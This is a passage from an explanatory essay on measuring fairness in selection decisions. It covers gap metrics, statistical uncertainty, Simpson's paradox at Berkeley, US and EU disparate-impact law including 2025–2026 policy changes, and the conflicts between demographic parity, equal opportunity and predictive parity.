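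The plain difference did badly when the protected group made up 90% of the pool and 90% of people were accepted. Even the harshest possible ranking then produces a gap of only 11 points, because 100% of the favoured group and 89% of the protected group are accepted. Žliobaitė treats this as a fault in the measure. It is a fault if the aim is to find out how a model ranks people, but 11 points accurately describes the difference in applicants' chances. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) gives a more systematic checklist of eight properties, including whether the distribution of a measure's values stays the same as the balance of outcomes or groups changes.

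### Comparing whole score distributions

If the number of places changes from one round to the next, an auditor may want a score for the ranking as a whole. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, show why with four people who score 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 and belong alternately to two groups. At a threshold of 0.5, one person from each group gets in and the gap is zero. At 0.6, only the last person gets in and the gap is 50 points. (The paper gives 67, apparently by mistake.)

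They propose two measures that use every score. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the density curves of the two groups' scores, and let $F_A(x)$ and $F_B(x)$ be the shares of each group that score $x$ or less. The area between the density curves (ABPC) and the area between the cumulative curves (ABCC) are

$$\text{ABPC} = \int_0^1 |f_A(x)-f_B(x)|\,dx, \qquad \text{ABCC} = \int_0^1 |F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\,dx.$$

ABPC runs from 0 to 2 and ABCC from 0 to 1. Each is zero only when both groups have the same distribution of scores, in which case every threshold gives equal selection rates. The difference between the cumulative curves at a given score is the risk difference at that threshold, so ABCC is the average risk difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

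| Threshold | Places filled | Risk difference | Contribution to ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 700 | 75 points | 0.150 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 400 | 25 points | 0.075 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 12.5 points | 0.025 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worked pool has an ABCC of 0.25. Three-fifths of that comes from thresholds that would admit 700 people, and a tenth from thresholds that would admit 200. For an employer with 200 places, the ABCC therefore mostly reflects thresholds it will never use.

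De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, make this objection and count only the area above the lowest threshold the decision maker might use. If that threshold is 0.6, the worked pool's ABCC falls from 0.25 to 0.025. Part of the fall is due to the narrower range, so scores for different ranges aren't comparable. They have in mind lenders or marketing departments that make decisions continuously while their budgets change. They note that when all the decisions are made in one batch, group-specific thresholds can equalise the selection rates directly.

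Averaging can also hide a large gap at a single threshold. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024) compares two models trained for fairness on the Adult data. One had the lower ABCC (0.066 against 0.072), but its largest gap at any threshold was 24 points, compared with 14 for the other. The paper recommends reporting the largest gap, smoothed so that a spike over a very narrow range of scores doesn't count. In the worked pool, the largest gap is 75 points, again at thresholds that would admit 700 people.

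Another problem with ABCC is that it depends on the numerical scale of the scores, whereas a selector with fixed places uses only their order. Squaring every score in the worked pool would not change who is selected, however many places there are, but it would lower ABCC from 0.25 to about 0.16. ABPC would not change, but it has the opposite weakness of ignoring how far apart two scores are. It treats the difference between 0.30 and 0.29 the same as the difference between 0.30 and 0.10.

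Results from Han and colleagues suggest that the scale matters in practice. They tested adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict people's gender from the scores and trains the main model to prevent this. On the Adult data, this cut ABCC from 0.26 to 0.006, but average ABPC only fell from 0.99 to 0.88, with wide variation over ten runs. The model probably squeezed the scores into a narrow range but kept the groups partly separate within it. If so, choosing the top 200 by those scores could still produce a large gap.

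A plot of the risk difference at each cut-off avoids most of these problems. *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust a model's predictions, reports the gap and the accuracy at 25 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. For a selector, the number of places would be a better horizontal axis than the threshold, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

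A gap between two groups may also be partly due to chance, especially in a small pool. The usual 95% confidence interval starts from the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples. For the worked pool it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{600} + \frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{400}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 8 to 17 points. In a pool a tenth the size, with 15 of 60 people selected from A and 5 of 40 from B, the gap is still 12.5 points, but the interval runs from about −3 to 28. The smaller pool is compatible with no underlying gap, and also with one more than twice as large as the gap observed.

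The interval describes the process behind the decisions, as if the applicants were a sample from a larger population. If the question is only what happened to these 100 applicants, there is no sampling error.

The calculation also assumes that the scoring rule is fixed. If a model learns the scores from data, a slightly different training set could move people across the cut-off. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that this can happen even when nobody's score is exactly at the threshold, so its method also has to limit how often the fitted and true decisions disagree.

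The standard formula also treats the decisions as independent, but when the number of places is fixed, each place that goes to A is one that B can't have. Fisher's exact test keeps the number of places and the group sizes fixed and calculates how often a lottery would produce a result at least this uneven. In the pool of 100, a lottery for 20 places would give group B eight places on average, and five or fewer about 10% of the time. Including equally unlikely results in B's favour raises this to about 20%, so the result is weak evidence of anything but luck. In the full pool, fewer than one in 100,000 lotteries would give B 50 or fewer of the 200 places.

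Courts also use significance tests, but these don't measure how large a gap is. Žliobaitė warns that a statistically significant gap can be trivial, and that a real gap may not reach significance in a small sample. With 100,000 applicants in the same mix and an overall selection rate of about 20%, a one-percentage-point gap would be almost four standard errors from zero.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, designed a test that changes its method with the size of the group. They count people by group and outcome, as in the table for the worked pool. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the standard interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible proportions as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts, and draws many plausible values of the gap. The middle 95% of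 these values form the interval. The pool of 100 would need the Bayesian method because only five members of B were selected, and its interval would be about −4 to 26 points.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when 90% of people are rejected, the test cannot find a group of fewer than 35 people at a disadvantage, even if all of them are rejected. This is because 35 people who each have a 10% chance of selection would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time by luck alone.

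They compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using 20 random splits each of the Adult data and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For one small group in COMPAS, the 10-point rule found a violation in about half the splits, while their test found none. For a large group in the Adult data, the 10-point rule missed a gap that their test detected.

This is a good reason to report intervals, but Ferrara and colleagues go further and define a violation as a statistically significant gap. Whether a group counts as unfairly treated then depends partly on how much data the auditor has. An auditor could instead choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and check whether the whole interval lies above or below it. With a limit of 5 points, the full pool in the worked example would clearly fail, and the result for the pool of 100 would be inconclusive.

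Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, combine the gap and its uncertainty into one score for ranking decision makers. They imagine two companies that each accept every applicant from one group and none from the other. The company with fewer applicants ranks higher, because its record is weaker evidence of unfairness. If neither company has a gap, the one with more applicants ranks higher. In their example formula, greater certainty improves the score only when the gap is below 50 points. The full worked pool therefore scores slightly better than the pool of 100 (0.75 against 0.74), because its gap of 12.5 points is more certain. Gaps rarely approach 50 points in a competitive selection, so greater certainty about a disadvantage would usually improve the score.

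### Many small groups

Chance has a stronger effect on the largest gap in selection rates when there are more groups. Suppose a lottery gives out 200 places among 1,000 people. If they form two groups of 500, the gap will average about 2 percentage points. If they form 20 groups of 50, the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 21 points, even though everyone had the same chance.

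*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in all six summary measures it tested, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the average deviation. Its simulations divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size, and the bias grew with the number of groups. An audit of 40 language groups and 15 age groups can therefore find a larger gap by language than by age even if the true variation is the same.

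Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. Calculating an interval for the result is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the observed data and recalculates the measure, but each resample adds a second layer of noise. In a simulation of 100 groups with identical true rates, none of 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. When they corrected for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

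In a test on the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's success in identifying high earners differed by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so equal performance remained possible. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

Their correction applies to the variance, which is harder to explain to an employer than a gap between two selection rates. An auditor who prefers the largest gap can shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the gap each time to see how large a gap to expect from chance. With 20 groups of 50 and 200 places, a gap of 21 percentage points would be unremarkable.

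## Does a gap in selection rates show discrimination?

The 12.5-point gap in the full worked pool is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the employer treated anyone unfairly. Everyone who scored 0.8 got a place and nobody else did. Group B has the lower selection rate because a smaller share of its members scored 0.8.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates whatever the applicants' qualifications, so by this standard any gap is unfair. Some people want equal rates for their own sake, for example because they think a public university should serve every group equally. Others care about a gap because it may be evidence that a selector has treated equally good applicants differently, but that inference depends on assumptions.

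*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) states two of the assumptions needed to infer discrimination from a gap in selection rates. The first is that, within each field of study, male and female applicants do not differ in any quality that legitimately bears on admission. The second is that the fields that attract more women are not harder or easier to get into for other reasons. If either assumption fails, a gap can appear without any unfair treatment. A selector can also discriminate without producing a gap. If one group's applicants were better qualified on average, equal selection rates could mean that they had to meet a higher standard.

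### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

Bickel and colleagues studied the 12,763 applicants for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted the same total number of people, but men and women at equal rates, about 277 more women would have got in.

Each department chose its own students, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. They set aside 16 that had no female applicants or turned nobody away. Of the remaining 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men.

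Freedman, Pisani and Purves printed figures for the six largest departments in their textbook *Statistics* (1978), with letters in place of names.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20.3 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5.0 points |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 2.9 points |
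| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −1.8 points |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 3.8 points |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1.1 points |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | 14.2 points |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to those two departments, compared with only 7% of the women. The other four admitted between 6% and 35%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

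### Splitting the gap

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) turned this comparison into a measure in *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making*. They split the risk difference into a part that a chosen variable explains and a part that it doesn't. For Berkeley, let $p_{M,e}$ and $p_{W,e}$ be the shares of men and of women who apply to department $e$, and let $r_{M,e}$ and $r_{W,e}$ be their admission rates there. The explained part is

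$$D_{\text{expl}}=\sum_e (p_{M,e}-p_{W,e})\,\frac{r_{M,e}+r_{W,e}}{2}.$$

This is the gap that would remain if each department admitted men and women at the same rate, halfway between their actual rates. Subtracting it from the total leaves the unexplained part, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{unexpl}}=\sum_e \frac{p_{M,e}+p_{W,e}}{2}\,(r_{M,e}-r_{W,e}).$$

The unexplained part is an average of the gaps within departments, weighted by how popular each department is with the two groups. The explained part comes from men and women applying to different departments. For example, 30.7% of the men and 5.9% of the women applied to department A. Multiplying the difference between those shares by the midpoint of the department's two admission rates, 72.2%, adds 17.9 points to the explained part. Over all six departments, the explained part is 17.8 points. The total gap is only 14.2 points, so the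 unexplained part is −3.6 points, meaning that women did slightly better than men after allowing for department. Nearly all of the unexplained part comes from department A.

The midpoint is a convention, because nobody knows what rate a fair department would have used. Weighting the gaps by where the men applied gives −7.1 points, while weighting by where the women applied gives −0.1. All three calculations remove the gap in men's favour, but whether women had a notable advantage depends on which one is used.

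Conditional demographic disparity has a similar purpose but a different formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) recommended it in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* as standard statistical evidence for European discrimination cases. The analyst subtracts a group's share of the people accepted from its share of the people rejected. At Berkeley, women made up 46% of rejections and 32% of admissions across the six departments, a disparity of 0.14. Calculating the disparity within each department and averaging the results, weighted by number of applicants, gives −0.02.

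### When the explanation is itself unfair

Both measures depend on the choice of explanatory variable. If an analyst uses the score band in the worked pool, the unexplained difference is zero and the scores "explain" all 12.5 points. This is because the employer took everyone in the top band and nobody from the other two, which leaves no gap within any band. The same would be true of any selector who applied one cut-off to everybody, even if the scores were worthless.

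Now suppose the scores are inaccurate. The 50 members of group B in the middle band are there only because former managers marked them down, and they would succeed as often as people in the top band. The employer still rejects all 50, but the unexplained difference is still zero, because it compares people with equal scores and so doesn't detect bias in the scores themselves.

Bickel and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They largely cleared the admissions committees but blamed earlier stages of education, which they thought steered women away from mathematics and towards crowded, poorly funded fields. Berkeley was also partly responsible, because a university can influence how many places each department has. If it had cut places in the departments that women preferred, a comparison within departments would not have detected the harm as long as every committee was even-handed.

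*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if group membership affects it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice is one of its examples. The hard part is deciding which effects to accept, and the definition leaves that to moral or legal judgement. This seems right, because the admissions table can't show whether women chose their departments freely.

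An analyst can at least check who controls an explanatory variable. An applicant's choice of department is a better explanatory variable than a manager's rating, and a rating by the people suspected of discrimination is about the worst. It also helps to publish the total gap beside the conditional one and to use few explanatory variables. Department B had only 25 female applicants, so splitting them further by degree and test score would leave almost nobody to compare.

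### Equal rates and careless selection

Conditional measures address the worry that demographic parity overstates discrimination. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that demographic parity can also miss serious unfairness, because it constrains how many people are selected from each group but not which people.

In one example, a group steers its most able students into engineering, while the rest of the population steers its most able into finance. An employer that recruits only finance graduates could select equal proportions of both groups and still miss the first group's best candidates. In another, a hostile selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify discrimination later. In a third, an advertiser shows its offer to equal shares of two groups but picks the members of one group who are least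 likely to take it up.

In the worked pool, an employer could give 120 places to members of A from the top band and 80 places to members of B from the lowest band. Both groups would have a selection rate of 20%, so the risk difference would be zero. But about 96 of the 120 people selected from A would succeed, compared with only about 8 of the 80 from B. If the employer chose the highest scorers within each group, the rates would also be equal, but 58 of the people selected from B would succeed.

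Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar people similarly. If $d(x,y)$ measures how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of each outcome for applicant $x$, then the requirement is

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Two nearly identical applicants must have nearly identical chances. This rules out the token selection above, since members of B in the top band would lose to people in their own group with much lower scores. But someone has to supply $d$, and a distance based on biased ratings has the same flaw as a biased explanatory variable.

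Demographic parity ignores who is qualified, and that flaw is also the best reason to keep it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that biased data on qualifications can't distort a comparison of selection rates, because the comparison doesn't use that data. If a firm discriminated in the past and trains a model on its old hiring decisions, a test of the model's accuracy may not reveal a problem, but the gap in selection rates would still be visible.

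A model that scores everyone at random gives both groups the same expected selection rate, but it has no value to an employer.

How much the objection matters depends on the selector's motives. An employer that wants good staff has its own reason to choose carefully within each group. If past bias lowered everyone's score in group B by the same amount, the ranking within B would still be sound. Equal rates would offer group B little protection from an employer that resents the requirement, because it has no such reason to choose carefully.

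### How American law uses the gap

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded disproportionate numbers of black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

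A gap in selection rates is only the beginning of a disparate impact case. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

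The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC text of the guidelines, 2024 edition). The worked pool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold. Moving 20 places from A to B would raise the ratio to 0.81.

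Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying, while a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual mix of applicants.

Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem of small numbers with a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The firm fails the four-fifths rule, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the opposite direction. Courts therefore tend to rely on significance tests such as Fisher's exact test, usually with a cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%. Some also require the gap to be large enough to matter.

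At the second step, the employer in the worked pool would have a strong defence, because its scores are accurate. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact normally has to validate the procedure, for example with data showing that scores predict job performance. Employers find validation slow and expensive, so many try to avoid a gap that would require it.

The third step is the closest the law comes to weighing fairness against utility. Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. Suppose the employer in the worked pool had 250 places, so that 200 people tied at 0.6 for the last 50. A lottery among them would give about 37 or 38 places to A, and the selection-rate ratio would stay near 0.5. If all 50 places went to B instead, both groups would have a selection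 rate of 25%. The expected number of qualified people selected would be 190 either way.

An American employer couldn't break the tie by race, because that would be intentional discrimination. It would need a neutral method with a similar effect, such as a different but equally good test. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that developers can often build several models of similar accuracy with quite different gaps between groups. This suggests that useful alternatives exist. But very few plaintiffs have won at this step, perhaps because outsiders rarely have the data to find such alternatives.

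### Why passing the four-fifths rule isn't enough

The four-fifths rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court described it as no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and appeals courts have found evidence of disparate impact when the ratio of selection rates was above 0.8.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is an extreme example. The city's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. More than 98% of the tests on black officers came back negative, as did more than 99% of those on white officers. The ratio of these two rates was about 0.99, but black officers were more than four times as likely to test positive, and over eight years the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The appeal court held that this difference was enough to establish a disparate impact, and sent the case back for a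 decision on whether the test was justified.

The result can also depend on which stage of the process an employer measures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of the black candidates for promotion and 80% of the white candidates passed a written test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the original black candidates and 14% of the white ones. These final rates showed no adverse impact on black candidates, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence for the test, since the black candidates who failed it were not considered further. The Uniform Guidelines are more lenient. Agencies following them don't usually examine the separate stages if the overall process has no adverse impact, though this policy doesn't stop a rejected candidate from suing.

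Software makes it easier to pass the four-fifths rule without improving anything for applicants. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model, remove the features that contribute to a gap and rebuild it until it passes. Developers also choose the test data, and adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group raises that group's measured selection rate without affecting real applicants. Even without such manipulation, a result applies only to the applicant pool tested, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. An employer could also choose a cut-off score at which the groups' pass rates are similar, but the gap would reappear if managers then interviewed people in order of score.

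An employer that passes the four-fifths rule can still face a claim of intentional discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds are the most direct way to equalise selection rates, but an employer that used them on an employment test to pass the four-fifths rule would break the law.

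### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary gives selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

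For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In the worked pool, that would be half of group A and a quarter of group B, a ratio of 0.5. With 200 places, the ratio of actual selection rates is also 0.5. With 600 places, the last 200 would all go to members of A, because people in the lowest band score 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. The ratio of actual selection rates would then be 0.30 (25% against 83.3%), but the published ratio would still be 0.5.

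In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check. But the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

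The city has done little to find out. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### Federal policy since April 2025

In May 2023 the EEOC confirmed, in *Title VII and AI* (2023), that its approach to adverse impact applied to hiring software. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. He also asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. The order's main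 argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will balance their workforces by race.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The change took longer in employment because Congress has written disparate impact into Title VII, which covers employment, but not into Title VI.

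The most detailed statement of the government's position is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's legal advisers gave the EEOC on 9 June 2026. They concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, and that disparate impact is lawful only as a way of detecting practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. Their reading changes every step of a case:

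| Step | Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Office of Legal Counsel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an impact | A ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence; the employer then examines each part of its process | The person suing must show which practice caused the gap |
| Justification | The employer validates the procedure, often with detailed studies | Tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary |
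| Alternatives | The employer looks for equally valid procedures with less impact | The person suing must prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

Employers can defend any gap in selection rates by validating their procedure, so the legal advisers overstate what the guidelines require when they object in their opinion that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone. The real dispute is over how difficult this defence should be. The advisers count between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and argue that this burden pushes employers towards racial balancing. Raghavan and Kim describe developers rebuilding models until they pass, which lends some support to the claim that employers respond to the gap itself.

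The opinion also creates a problem for anyone looking for a less discriminatory alternative. It treats even a neutral practice as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be liable for choosing one of two equally accurate models because it was fairer by race.

Former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years enforced the ban on disparate impact alongside the ban on intentional discrimination. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that no other justice joined. In that case, New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better on it. The Court ruled against the city under Title VII and left the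 constitutional question open.

Agencies have acted on the opinion without waiting for the courts. In July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued an interim rule that removed the Uniform Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The same month, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that larger employers have filed since 1966, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. These reports count current workers by sex, race and job category, so they show where a group is scarce but not its selection rate. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with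 criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and has put this on its regulatory agenda. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review by October. The EEOC had not announced a final rescission by early December 2026.

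*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Courts don't have to follow the opinion. An employer with a large gap is now much less likely to face a federal investigation, but a rejected applicant can still sue, and a court can still treat the gap as the first step in a case.

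### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls the equivalent idea indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar wording for sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The necessity requirement is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, which would accept a plausible link to the job.

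The EU has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British law that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years with an employer. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The ratio is 0.89 and the gap is 8.5 points, but women were 38% more likely than men to lack protection. The court didn't think the difference looked considerable at first sight. It added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords later found, by a majority, that the disadvantage was large enough to need justification, but it accepted the government's reasons for the rule.

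European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and what counts as a good reason for it. Wachter and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes it impossible to build the European test for discrimination into software. Conditional demographic disparity can provide consistent figures, but a court still has to decide which explanatory variables are legitimate.

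The reason for a gap may also remain unknown. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass before they could be promoted. The pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the white pass rate, and nobody could explain why. The court ruled that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but did not have to show why it did. The employer could still try to justify the test.

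## What does equal opportunity require, and when does it conflict with equal selection rates?

Demographic parity compares all of one group's applicants with all of another's, whether or not they are qualified. Equal opportunity compares only the qualified ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it as the requirement that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. If $\hat{Y}=1$ means that a person wins a place, $Y=1$ means that they would succeed, and $G$ is their group, then

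$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

This probability is the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the same probability for unqualified people ($Y=0$). A stricter condition from the same paper, equalised odds, requires both rates to match across groups.

Predictive parity instead requires that the same share of selected people be qualified in each group. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV).

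The top-band selection in the worked pool gives these results:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 120/300 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 30/300 = 10% | 10/300 = 3.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 120/150 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Selection rate | 150/600 = 25% | 50/400 = 12.5% |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold exactly, although the risk difference is 12.5 percentage points. Equalised odds fails because an unqualified member of A is three times as likely to get in as an unqualified member of B. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the library summarises equalised odds by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which here is 6.7 points. Neither equalised odds nor demographic parity implies the other, although the same guide calls equalised odds stricter.

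Hardt and colleagues' main argument for their two conditions is that a perfect selector can meet them. If a lender could foresee who would repay and lent to exactly those people, both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. These decisions would violate demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

### Equal selection rates and unequal base rates

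If the employer equalises the selection rates by taking the 120 highest scorers from A and the 80 highest from B, 96 of those selected from A and 58 of those selected from B are qualified. The true positive rate falls to 32% in A and rises to 58% in B, so a qualified applicant from B is almost twice as likely to be selected as one from A.

A group's selection rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by how many of its members are qualified:

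$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR},$$

where $p$ is the base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$\text{risk difference} = (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The result is zero only if the base rates are equal or if qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with an imaginary bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In one of their cases, the bank shortlists 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. This satisfies both equal selection rates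 and equalised odds, but the shortlist is no better than one drawn at random.

Equal opportunity sets no condition on false positives, so it can hold alongside equal selection rates without a lottery. In the worked pool, though, the employer would have to pass over better candidates from B to achieve this. At most 96 of the 120 places for A can go to qualified people, a true positive rate of 32%. To match that rate, only 32 of the 80 places for B could go to qualified people. The employer could do this by choosing 20 people from B's top band, 20 from the middle and 40 from the lowest.

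Better prediction wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose the employer knew exactly who was qualified and selected half of the qualified people in each group. It would select 150 people from A and 50 from B, so the risk difference would still be 12.5 points, even though everyone selected would succeed.

### Why error rates and predictive values conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, software that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida,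 to show why the two measures had to disagree.

Her argument uses an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

(She writes the last term, the true positive rate, as one minus the false negative rate.) The formula comes from counting the false positives in a group of $N$ people. There are $pN \times \text{TPR}$ true positives and, on average, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives for each one. Dividing the total number of false positives by the $(1-p)N$ unqualified people gives the false positive rate.

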